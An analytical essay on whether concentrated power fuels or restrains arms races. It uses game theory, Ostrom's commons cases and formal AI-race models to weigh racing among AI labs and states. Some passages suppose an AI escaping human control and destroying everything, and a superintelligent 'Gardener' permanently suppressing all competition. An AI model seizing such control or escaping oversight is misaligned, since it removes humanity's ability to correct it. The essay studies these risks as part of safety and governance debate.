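# Whether concentrated power drives or suppresses arms races

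## What the dispute is about

Firms, states, teams and athletes sometimes speed up, arm themselves or drop precautions only because their rivals do. People who study these races disagree about whether concentrated power drives or suppresses them. Some hold that many independent competitors push each other into cutting safety, and that having fewer competitors, or one authority above them, would stop this. Others hold that concentrated power starts races, because rivals fear it and want it for themselves. The argument is now liveliest over artificial intelligence (AI), where a handful of companies and two superpowers, the United States and China, are competing. Many of them name artificial general intelligence (AGI) as their goal, meaning an AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level.

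*What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), makes the most general case for a single authority. Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. Singletons could differ in almost every other respect, but all of them could solve global coordination problems, of which he lists dangerous arms races first. He suggests that a world with many independent powers at the top may be unable to solve these problems, because each power can see that everyone would gain from slowing down but none can make the others do it. This is often called a multipolar trap. Bostrom also warns that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad."

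Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, holds the opposite view. In April 2026, after someone threw an incendiary device at his house, he wrote that AI has a "ring of power dynamic" and "makes people do crazy things", as PC Gamer's *It has a real ring of power dynamic to it* reported. He was referring to Tolkien's ring, which gives its owner mastery over everyone else, and he meant that the thought of being the one to control AGI makes people act this way. The strongest version of the argument is that a prize of sole control gives every racer two reasons to hurry, since each wants the prize and fears someone else having it. Both reasons apply even if there are only two rivals. Altman proposes sharing the power through democratic institutions and through tools in the hands of individuals. He is not neutral, since he runs one of the leading companies, and PC Gamer questioned why an unelected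 executive should have a stake at all if the aim is to democratise the technology. But the worry does not depend on him. The essay *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* uses the same image to argue that an organisation expected to gain great power will attract people who seek power. It also concedes to the other camp that spreading development over many projects may make high safety standards harder to coordinate.

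Both claims can be true because they concern different moments. Bostrom's main argument describes a world in which the authority already exists, while Altman worries about the contest to become that authority. Bostrom himself warned that creating a singleton by force, while other powers could still resist, might be damaging and risky. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies that warning to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything) before China. His plan seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war if it were losing the race. An American monopoly could also empower dictators at home, as well as keep out foreign ones.

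### Arms races and races to the bottom

In an arms race, each side speeds up or builds more because the others do, and their relative positions stay much the same. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, described the textbook case in Time. Two enemies both buy weapons and end up poorer without either gaining an advantage, but either one would lose if it alone stopped buying.

In a race to the bottom, competitors each lower a standard, such as safety, to avoid losing to those who lower it first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how this could happen among AI companies. One company moves money from safety testing to faster development. This raises its expected ranking and lowers everyone else's, so the others cut their testing too. The companies end up ranked roughly as they would have been anyway, but with riskier products.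 In the worst case, they keep cutting until winning has almost no value.

Rivals in an arms race build up their capabilities, while rivals in a race to the bottom lower their standards, and either can happen without the other. Two states can double their missile stocks while guarding them as carefully as ever. Two factories can compete by dumping more waste in a river without either growing. In AI the two tend to occur together because testing takes time, and a company can move faster by testing less.

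Rivalry of this kind can benefit other people. A price war hurts sellers but helps buyers, which is why competition law protects it. Askell and colleagues think rivalry becomes a problem when it causes harm that falls on people outside the transaction or that customers cannot see when they buy. They also ask why drug companies, which badly want to reach the market early, do not constantly race to the bottom on safety. They think the likeliest answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure have raised minimum safety to a level most people accept, which did not require the companies to merge.

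### Three meanings of concentrated power

The drug company example shows that "concentrated power" can refer to the racers, the authority over them, or the prize.

How concentrated a race is depends on how few parties take part and how far ahead the leader is. A race between two equals may still be fierce, and a leader with a long head start can be careful even in a crowded field. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* treats the size of the American lead over China as the main influence on how hard the United States will race. Speeding up now might therefore reduce racing later, if the United States then uses the extra lead to be more cautious.

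Authority is concentrated when one body can make and enforce rules for all the racers, however many there are. A singleton in Bostrom's sense could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. It might not even be a government, since a moral code that everyone follows and helps to enforce would qualify.

A prize is more concentrated when more of the reward goes to whoever finishes first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and treats the concentration of the prize separately from the leader's head start. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where coming first brings nothing extra, to 1, where the winner takes all. The smaller this advantage is, the less the states need to fear losing control of the technology for a mutual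 pause to suit them both. They need to fear it more when they are nearly equal, because cutting corners is most tempting then.

Some positions that look contradictory are coherent once the different meanings of "concentrated power" are separated. Bostrom wants concentrated authority partly to keep the prize from being concentrated. He argues that a singleton set up in advance could spread the benefits more equally than one that grew out of a single state's technological breakthrough. Someone who favours a strict regulator over dozens of small companies wants authority to be more concentrated and everything else less so. An American nationalist may want one racer far ahead and no authority above it. *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* considers a mixed arrangement, in which a single project trains the most powerful models and licenses many companies to adapt and sell them. The essay expresses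 reservations about this arrangement because it would spread sales across many companies but leave control in one place.

OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* shows how loose the ordinary vocabulary is. The company says a future of broadly distributed power is the safer one. A reader could take that as support for many AI developers, for a few developers with many users, or for public control over all developers, which are very different policies.

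The meanings also interact, which causes much of the difficulty. Rivals have reason to race for any authority strong enough to halt a race. Fear of the technology can also help concentrate power. In an August 2026 interview, covered in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered...*, Altman suggested that alarm about AI escaping human control could help a few companies or people end up controlling it.

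### When going fast is the sensible choice

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain how sensible people end up racing. Suppose two AI labs each choose to be careful or fast. In each cell below, the first number is what Lab A gets and the second is what Lab B gets. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters for now.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B is fast |
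|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Lab A is fast** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A gets 5 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If Lab B goes fast, Lab A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. Going fast is better for Lab A either way, and the same reasoning applies to Lab B, so both go fast and get 1 each when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Neither lab has made a mistake, and both already know they would be better off if both were careful, so telling them this doesn't change what they do.

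The outcome in which both go fast is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good, and a game can have more than one. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would prefer the other shop.

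The game changes if a lab that goes fast against a careful rival gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because courts make it pay for accidents or because a hastily built system is likely to hurt its own maker. If Lab B is careful, Lab A now does better to be careful too (3 against 2). If Lab B is fast, Lab A still does better to be fast (1 against 0). There are now two equilibria, one in which both labs are careful and one in which both are fast. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, in which each side is careful if it expects the other to be.

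If *p* is the probability that the other lab will be careful, being careful is worth 3*p* on average and going fast is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Being careful is therefore the better choice when *p* is above one half. In the original table, no value of *p* is high enough. Askell and colleagues use the general version of this calculation to list what helps cooperation: more trust, a bigger shared gain from mutual care, a smaller loss for the lab that is careful alone, less to gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a worse result when everyone is reckless. For instance, if the careful lab's payoff against a fast rival rose from 0 to 0.5, *p* would only have to be above one third.

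They add that real companies interact repeatedly, so a lab that cheats can expect retaliation later, which makes cooperation easier than a single-round model suggests. This argument is weaker if AI advances so abruptly that only one round matters.

If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, usually with penalties, and an authority over all the racers is the obvious candidate. If it is an assurance game, the labs may need only reliable evidence about each other. Much of the case for concentrated authority therefore depends on which game the racers are playing.

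### Whether there is a race at all

Some writers reject the premise that there is a race. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI competition has no finish line and that leads do not last, because knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later, partly because o1 had shown everyone that the approach worked, so a leader's progress can also speed up its rivals. Scott Alexander's essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes a similar point from history. Somebody was first with electricity and with cars, and no country rules the world as a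 result. He makes an exception for an AI that crosses some threshold and improves itself at runaway speed, which would give the contest a finish line. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even this would produce a lasting lead, since chips and electricity would still be scarce.

If Arbel and Tokson are right, the prize for winning the race is small, and both camps have less reason for urgency. Safety standards, slower development and treaties become ordinary policy options again. They also think that talk of a race is partly self-fulfilling, because each country sees the other's defensive investment as a threat and responds.

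Yet AI can be an arms race without a finish line. The two weapon-buyers in Grace's example have no finish line, and they are the textbook arms race. Askell and colleagues also allow for a perpetual race, in which companies hurry just to stay ahead. Leaks of knowledge may make AI a purer arms race, since everyone spends more and nobody pulls away. But they undercut the belief, which Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* calls dominant in Washington, that whoever reaches AGI first will hold a durable and possibly permanent advantage.

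Another objection accepts that people are racing but denies that racing serves them. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" AI races, one among companies and one between superpowers. That is hard to dispute as a description of behaviour. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, separates behaviour from incentives by imagining cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same. No one knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, and the other cities' haste is no evidence either way.

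*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates whether building AI is worthwhile when a rival has paused. Winning is worth *W*, and *q* is the chance that the AI escapes control and destroys everything, a loss of size *D*. If a world where nobody builds is worth zero, building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. Building is therefore worse than also pausing whenever *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*), and the race is then an assurance game, in which each side does best to pause if the other does. The threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

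The essay responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that a country which pauses has no way to retaliate if its rival secretly builds a well-behaved AGI. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a similar pressure: in a winner-takes-all contest, states will accept a high chance of catastrophe because certain defeat looks worse. That fear applies only when the rival is building. It explains why two racing states find it hard to stop, but it gives neither a reason to break a pause that the other is keeping. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the other side is keeping the pause. And the game is still a prisoner's dilemma for a leader who thinks disaster very unlikely, or who values victory so highly that the risk can't reach the threshold for pausing.

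### Four questions to ask of any race

Arguments about payoffs can go on indefinitely because nobody can look up the true numbers. We can check them against actual races if we know four things about each race: how many racers there were and how close together they were; how large the prize was and whether the racers could divide it, as sellers divide a market, or only one could have it; whether anyone could enforce a limit on all the racers at once; and how the race turned out.

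Bostrom's side predicts that races will worsen as independent racers join and ease when somebody gains the power to bind them all. Altman's side expects races to start or quicken when one racer looks likely to take everything, even if there are only two racers. These predictions are hard to test when several conditions change together. For example, a government that merges its AI companies reduces the number of racers at home, but it may also convince a foreign rival that the winner will take all. If the race then sped up, that alone would not show which change had caused it.

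## A lake of fish farms: the argument for a single controller

*Meditations on Moloch* (Scott Alexander, 2014) gave the multipolar trap its popular name, Moloch. Moloch is an ancient god of child sacrifice, and in a poem by Allen Ginsberg he stands for whatever keeps producing a world that nobody wants. Alexander argues that competition alone can produce such a world, as in any race to the bottom. His fourteen examples include arms races, sweatshops and cancer.

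*The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a repost of an older piece, describes a lake shared by a thousand identical fish farms, each with its own owner. In clean water, a farm earns $1,000 a month. But each farm's waste lowers the earnings of every farm, its own included, by $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each makes $700 a month.

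Then a farmer called Steve disconnects his filter. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he makes $999 while everyone else drops to $699. His neighbours notice and do the same. If *k* farms are polluting, a farm without a filter earns 1,000 − *k* and a farm with one earns 700 − *k*. Disconnecting always gains a farmer $299, however many others have done it. Once more than 300 farms are polluting, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they all started with, but none of them would gain by reconnecting, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players.

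Alexander rejects a voluntary pact to use filters. If everyone signs except one man, Mike, he makes $999 while each signatory makes $699, so every signatory would rather be in his position. Dividing the lake into private plots also fails, because waste drifts across the boundaries. His solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone without a filter. He points to the northern cod fishery off Canada, where crews kept fishing despite warnings until the fishery collapsed, since their competitors would have caught whatever they left.

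### Fewer owners instead of a king

Alexander doesn't consider what happens if one person buys several farms. An owner of *m* farms gets back *m* dollars from each filter, because removing one farm's waste adds $1 to the earnings of each farm. Filters therefore pay for themselves once someone owns more than 300 farms, whatever the other owners do.

| Equal owners | Farms each | What one filter returns to its owner | Filters? | Total profit a month |
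|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | $1 | No | $0 |
| 4 | 250 | $250 | No | $0 |
| 3 | about 333 | about $333 | Yes | $700,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | $1,000 | Yes | $700,000 |

Three owners would install every filter even without a ruler to make them, a pact or mutual trust. This is the simplest argument for having fewer competitors in a race, and proposals to merge AI companies into one project depend on a similar one.

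With four owners, each can still gain by cheating, but only slightly. If they all filter, each makes $175,000 a month, while one who cheats makes $187,500, or 7% more. Steve's gain from cheating was 43%. A modest fine might hold the four to their agreement, and so might fear of retaliation from the other three. Having fewer competitors can thus make a common rule easier to keep, even when there are still too many for self-interest alone to make them follow it.

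It matters whether the owners are equal. Suppose one company buys 301 farms and the other 699 stay independent. The company installs filters because they are profitable for it, but the independents don't. The company's farms then earn $1 a month each, or $301 in total, while each independent farm earns $301. Similarly, a dominant power in an arms race may have good reason to restrain itself, but that doesn't enable it to restrain the others, and they get most of the benefit.

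The cut-off also depends on the price of a filter. If a filter cost $600, the farms as a group would still gain from it, since each filter prevents $1,000 of damage. But if two owners held equal shares of the lake, each would get back only $500 per filter, so both would pollute.

Mergers do nothing about harm that falls outside the lake. Suppose the farms suffer only a fifth of the damage and a town downstream suffers the rest. Each filter still prevents $1,000 of harm, but someone who owned all thousand farms would get back only $200 of it, less than the filter costs, and would leave the filters off. Economists call the harm that a transaction does to outsiders an externality. Merging racers gives their owner a reason to prevent the harm they do to each other, but not the harm they do to everyone else. If the main danger of a race is to bystanders, a merger could leave most of the problem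 in place.

A sole owner also answers to nobody. He can pay his workers less and charge more for fish because workers and customers have no other farm on the lake to turn to. If he underestimates the damage that waste does, he has no neighbour with cleaner water to show him his mistake. The King of the Lake has the same weakness, and solves the problem only because the story assumes he wants the filters on.

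### The gardener and the singleton

Alexander writes that if one person coordinates everything, "then you risk Stalin", and that with no central authority at all, people fall into every trap there is. He thinks the appeal of monarchy is that a monarch has already won every competition, so competition can't push him into anything. But a king still faces competition, because he needs generals and officials to carry out his orders. Any of them might replace him, so he has to keep buying their loyalty.

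Alexander ends up favouring a single authority anyway, because he thinks an authority has to cover the whole competition to end it. Suppose one country escapes the traps at home and becomes what he calls a garden. Its neighbours keep competing with it, so it can join the race, lose it, or spend more and more on its defences.

He also expects the traps to get worse. Spare resources, physical limits and the need to please customers and voters now hold them back. For example, a coffee plantation can't treat its pickers too badly or they will leave, but that protection disappears once a robot can pick coffee more cheaply. Alexander expects technology to gradually remove the other restraints too, until only coordination remains. His remedy is a "Gardener" over the entire universe: a superintelligence that shares human values and is far enough ahead of everyone else to suppress all competition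 permanently.

The gardener is one kind of singleton, but Bostrom is more careful about what could go wrong. He notes that rival states limit the damage any one of them can do to itself. A badly run state falls behind, its people emigrate, ideas come in from abroad, other states may intervene, and reformers can point to somewhere better. A bad singleton would have none of these checks, and surveillance might let it last indefinitely. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it for this reason. He thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to states to international institutions. Someone could accept this forecast and still fear the result.

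Neither writer clearly shows how to get to a single controller safely. Alexander's gardener takes control by outrunning everyone else, not by agreement, and he thinks that several such systems developing at once would be disastrous. That makes it the kind of prize that Altman's ring comparison warns about. This danger is hard to see in the lake story because Steve simply declares himself king. If all thousand farmers could see that one of them was about to rule the lake for ever, they might well start buying guns.

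### Managing without a king

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom attacked the assumption that people in a trap can't change the rules themselves. The suspects in the prisoner's dilemma can't change the district attorney's terms because they are in jail, but fishermen who see each other every morning may be able to change theirs. Ostrom studied resources that many people use and that are hard to fence off, such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals. She received the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009 (Swissinfo).

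Her first objection to the king is that he may not know who is cheating. In the opening chapter, *Reflections on the commons*, she imagines two herders who share a meadow. Each makes 10 if both limit their herds and 0 if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder makes 11 and the other loses 1. She then adds an authority that fines overgrazers 2. If it never makes a mistake, overgrazing brings at most 9, so both herders limit their herds.

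Suppose instead that the authority judges correctly only 70% of the time, so that it fines 70% of overgrazers and 30% of the innocent. Against a restrained neighbour, restraint is now worth 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 and overgrazing 11 − 1.4 = 9.6. Both herders overgraze, and after fines each ends up with −1.4, which is worse than having no authority. With a fine of 2, the authority has to be right more than 75% of the time. For a fine of *F*, the required accuracy is 1/2 + 1/(2*F*), so a fine of 10 lowers it to 55%. But heavy fines fall on innocent herders too, and no fine works if the authority is right no more than half the time.

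Something like this happened when governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India took over forests that villages had managed for generations, on the theory that villagers couldn't look after them. The governments wrote elaborate rules but hired too few foresters to enforce them, and paid so little that foresters routinely supplemented their wages with bribes. Forests that had been open only to villagers became open to anyone, so central authority in these places created the trap it was supposed to prevent.

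Fishermen at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, found a way to limit competition themselves. About 100 of them worked there in boats of two or three. In the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently, and the competition was raising everyone's costs. Members of the local cooperative experimented for more than a decade before they had a system that worked. Each September they list every licensed fisherman and every usable site, with the sites far enough apart that one boat's nets don't block the next. They draw lots for starting places. Each boat then moves one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that, so that everyone has a fair chance at the fish that migrate along the coast and back.

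The rotation makes cheating easy to catch. If a fisherman takes a good spot out of turn, its rightful user will find him there at dawn, and the rest of the fleet will side with the rightful user. The few disputes that have arisen were settled in the coffeehouse. Alanya had many competitors and no single controller, but the fishermen could share the prize by taking turns, which may matter a great deal. Kaivanto (2018) shows mathematically that such a lottery enforces itself where the sites differ little in yield, because each fisherman does best to work his own site if the others work theirs. If one site were worth more than all the others together, a fisherman would have much more reason to break the rotation.

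Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, has kept its high pastures productive for centuries. Ostrom takes the case from the anthropologist Robert Netting. In 1483 the residents signed articles forming an association to regulate the alp, the forests and the wasteland. An outsider who bought land in the village got no right to the common pasture. A regulation of 1517 barred any citizen from sending more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter, which limited each herd to what its owner's hay could support. The official who collected the fines kept half, so he had a reason to look for offenders. Counting the cows took no extra effort, because each family's share of the summer's cheese already depended on how many it had sent.

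The villagers owned their gardens, fields and vineyards individually but kept the pasture in common, because they thought common ownership suited it better.

From these and other long-lived systems Ostrom drew eight design principles:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules fit local conditions, as Törbel's winter-hay rule did.
3. The people who live under the rules can help to change them.
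4. Users watch each other, or the people who do the watching answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and increase. In some Japanese villages, mounted patrols took cash and sake from a first offender in the common forest. Serious offenders could lose their horses and, in the end, their place in the village.
6. Disputes get a quick and cheap hearing. In Valencia a water court has met on Thursdays outside the cathedral for centuries.
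7. Governments respect the users' right to organise.
8. In larger systems, small organisations sit inside bigger ones, as Törbel's association sits inside a village, a canton and a country.

The last principle leads to polycentric governance, in which several overlapping centres make rules and none controls everything. Government still has a role. The Alanya fishermen deposit their list with the mayor and the local police each year, and national law gives cooperatives a say over local arrangements. Bostrom and Ostrom therefore disagree less than it first appears, because he allows for a singleton with great variety inside it, and her villages work partly because a state supports them.

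Ostrom also records failures by communities, including two other Turkish fisheries and irrigation schemes in Sri Lanka. Communities can enforce terrible rules, too. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and must help to kill anyone who refuses, complains or fails to enforce the rule. Every citizen hates the rule, but mutual monitoring and the certainty of punishment keep it going without a dictator.

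### Whether races give people enough time

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Moloch Hasn't Won* that most of the traps Alexander describes don't happen in practice. Coffee isn't routinely poisoned. Most communities get most people to do their share. Most countries spend a moderate and fairly steady part of their income on weapons, and the United States has long complained that its allies spend too little. Mowshowitz thinks pessimists assume something close to perfect competition, in which many sellers offer identical products, anyone can enter, and any seller whose scruples raise its costs goes out of business. Few real industries fit that description as well as a thousand identical fish farms do.

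This is good evidence against fatalism but weaker evidence against central authority. Food regulators help to keep poison out of coffee. American allies may spend little on defence because a much stronger country protects them, in which case concentrated power partly explains their restraint. Mowshowitz also makes an exception for AGI, against which he doesn't expect everyday resistance to hold.

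*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* suggests a smaller correction, that people who are 95% selfish would behave quite differently from people who are 100% selfish. As a rough test, suppose a farmer on the lake values a dollar of someone else's money at five cents. A filter is then worth about $51 to him, so he still won't pay $300 for it. But if his waste also did $9,000 of damage to a town downstream, the filter would be worth about $501 to him and he would install it. A little concern for others changes behavior most when the harm is far greater than the cost of preventing it. This gives some hope that racers would hold back from a dangerous race, provided they believe in the danger.

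Ostrom's conditions fit some races better than others. In a contest between a few companies or states, everyone usually knows who the members are. Monitoring is harder, because a racer may be able to hide what it is building, while an Alanya fisherman can see a boat in his spot. *Reflections on the commons* discusses the economist Mancur Olson's argument that large groups won't cooperate without coercion or some special incentive. Olson left the question open for middle-sized groups, which he defined by how noticeable each member's actions are, not by how many members there are. By that standard, five secretive racers could be harder to organise than a hundred fishermen who can see each other's boats.

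Repetition is a bigger problem for the argument. Suppose the thousand fish farmers agree that if anyone cheats, they will all switch off their filters for good. A cheater then earns $999 once and nothing afterwards, while a farmer who keeps the pact earns $700 a month for as long as the lake lasts. If δ is the chance each month that there will be another month, keeping the pact is worth 700/(1 − δ) on average. That beats $999 when δ is above about 30%, and an ordinary lake easily meets that condition. In a month that everyone knows to be the last, the threat deters no one, and the same would be true in an AI race with a single decisive round.

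Small first penalties also work only if everyone survives the first offence. The villagers could start with a penalty of a bottle of sake because one illegal load of timber didn't destroy the forest. If a single reckless act could cause a catastrophe, the rules have to prevent it, which requires much more intrusive inspection and probably someone with the power to intervene. Trial and error also becomes dangerous. Alanya's fishers needed a decade of it to find their rules, and Ostrom warns that sudden outside changes can leave a group too little time to adjust.

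People can sometimes govern themselves even when they risk irreversible harm. In southern California, Ostrom studied what she calls a competitive pumping race, in which water producers drew so much from the ground that the Pacific began to seep in. The loss would have been catastrophic if the sea had filled the basins. Producers in two neighbouring basins adopted different arrangements, and both groups prevented this. Years later, her student William Blomquist found the producers' own rules still working and the basins in much better condition. But the salt water came in gradually and the producers could sue each other in court, advantages that rival states racing towards a sudden breakthrough would not have.

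## What the first models say about adding a racer

In a race, unlike on Alexander's lake, the participants are trying to finish first. Economists began to model such contests by studying patents, where the first firm to make an invention gets the whole reward. In the model from Loury's *Market structure and innovation* (1979), identical firms each spend a sum on research at the start. Spending more makes an early discovery more likely, but the actual date depends on luck. As more firms join, each spends less because it is less likely to win, but the invention still arrives sooner because more firms are looking for it.

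Suppose that a firm must spend four times as much to double its speed, and that firms don't mind waiting for their money. If two firms compete, each spends 12.5% of the prize's value. With five firms, each spends only 8%, but total spending rises from 25% of the prize's value to 40%, and the average wait for the invention halves.

*Market structure and innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes one assumption in Loury's model by having firms pay for research as they go and stop paying when somebody wins. An extra rival still lowers a firm's chance of winning, but it also lowers the firm's expected bill, because the race will probably end sooner. As a result, each firm spends more per year. In the same example, going from two firms to five raises each firm's yearly spending by 78%.

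So an extra racer makes the race end sooner in both models, but whether it makes the others try harder depends on when they pay. The gap between racers also matters. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) found that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases. The paper explains this with a model in which competition spurs neck-and-neck firms and discourages laggards.

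Loury thought that rival firms spend more on research than is best for society. But the worst outcome of a patent race is wasted money, and the public may benefit from getting the invention early.

### A race that can end in disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI, in which hurrying is dangerous. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

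A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity may come from hatred, or from a prize that leaves nothing for the losers. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Nobody can enforce a limit on the teams.

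### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The teams are all in the same position, so they all choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

Now one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This changes the result only if the team was about to lose by less than ε, which has a probability of ε/μ however many teams there are. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the expected benefit is ε*es*/μ. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, ε, in the races that the team would have won anyway. It wins one race in *n*, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. The benefit and the cost are equal when

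*s* = μ/(*ne*),

and the teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, which is the result in the paper.

An extra team therefore doesn't change what each team gains by cutting corners, but it reduces what each expects to lose, since each is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter. The fish farmers had a similar problem, because each received only a thousandth of the benefit his filter produced.

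### When everyone knows who is ahead

Suppose instead that capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake if *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently if *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader chooses Δ/*e*, the highest safety level that meets this condition, or full safety if Δ is larger than *e*.

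If *n* capabilities fall at random between 0 and μ, they divide the range into *n* + 1 gaps, which are equal on average. The average lead is therefore μ/(*n* + 1), and average safety is μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when μ is no larger than *e*. When μ is larger, average safety is lower than this formula gives, because a lead bigger than *e* can't raise safety above 1. Armstrong and colleagues get the same result by adding up the risk over every possible lead.

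With μ = *e* = 1, the chances of disaster are:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 50% | 80% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone knows every capability | 67% | 83% |

The table shows how adding teams and informing them affect safety, but its numbers aren't forecasts, since nobody can measure μ or *e* for a real race. If μ were 5, even five bitter enemies would choose full safety as long as they were all ignorant. In the table, making capabilities public is exactly as harmful as adding one more ignorant team, because *n* informed teams and *n* + 1 ignorant teams both choose an average safety of 1/(*n* + 1).

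Knowing the size of the lead can sometimes make a race safer. Two ignorant teams choose a safety level of 0.5. If they learn that one of them leads by 0.8, the leader can raise its safety to 0.8. But if the lead is only 0.1, the leader drops to 0.1, because the second team could otherwise win by cutting its own safety slightly. The lead is less than 0.5 in three races out of four, so knowledge makes disaster more likely on average.

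### The leader's margin

Once capabilities are public, the risk of disaster depends only on the size of the leader's lead. A leader 0.6 ahead of four rivals runs a 40% risk, while a leader 0.1 ahead of a single rival runs a 90% risk. Extra teams are dangerous because one of them may be close behind the leader.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but a merger between trailing teams can make the race more dangerous. If three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the lead is 0.4 and the risk is 60%. If the two followers merge and reach 0.8 together, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. If the leader absorbs the second team instead, its lead is at least 0.5 and the risk is 50% or less.

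A long lead may not make a race safer if the rivals are hostile enough. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later model of races between states, a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Between very hostile states, risk can be higher when the gap is wide, presumably because a state that fears losing won't wait until the technology is safe.

### When an extra team lowers the risk

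In *Racing to the Precipice*, adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability *x* then chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take fewer precautions. The strongest team always wins, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak, which becomes less likely as teams join. But each team also takes fewer precautions when it has more rivals.

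Which effect is stronger depends on how much skill matters (μ). With enmity *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56% with two teams and 72% with five. With μ = 6, it is 2.1% with two and 0.5% with five. Five teams become safer than two when μ passes about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5%. If enmity is 0.1, they become safer when μ is about 1.2 and the risk is still 26%. Adding teams is therefore more likely to reduce the risk when losing is less bad.

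This result would be hard to use as an argument for breaking up a project because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

### What a small lead is worth

In this model, a team that falls even slightly behind is certain to lose. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 essay, argues that this sharp cutoff produces the model's result. If a tiny cut in safety turns certain defeat into certain victory, the cut is always worth making. The rival then has the same reason to cut a little further.

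The essay replaces the step with a slope, so that cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee a win. Whether a team should move money from safety to speed then depends on a ratio, the percentage fall in its chance of building a safe AI divided by the percentage rise in its chance of winning. The move is worthwhile only if this ratio is less than the share of the value of winning that the team would lose if its rival won. For instance, a team might raise its chance of winning from 50% to 51%, a relative gain of 2%, by letting its chance of a safe AI fall from 80% to 79.2%, a relative loss of 1%. The ratio is about half, so the team should do this only if it would lose more than about half the value of winning if its rival won. If the rival is so careful that the team would do better to let it win, the team should spend more on safety.

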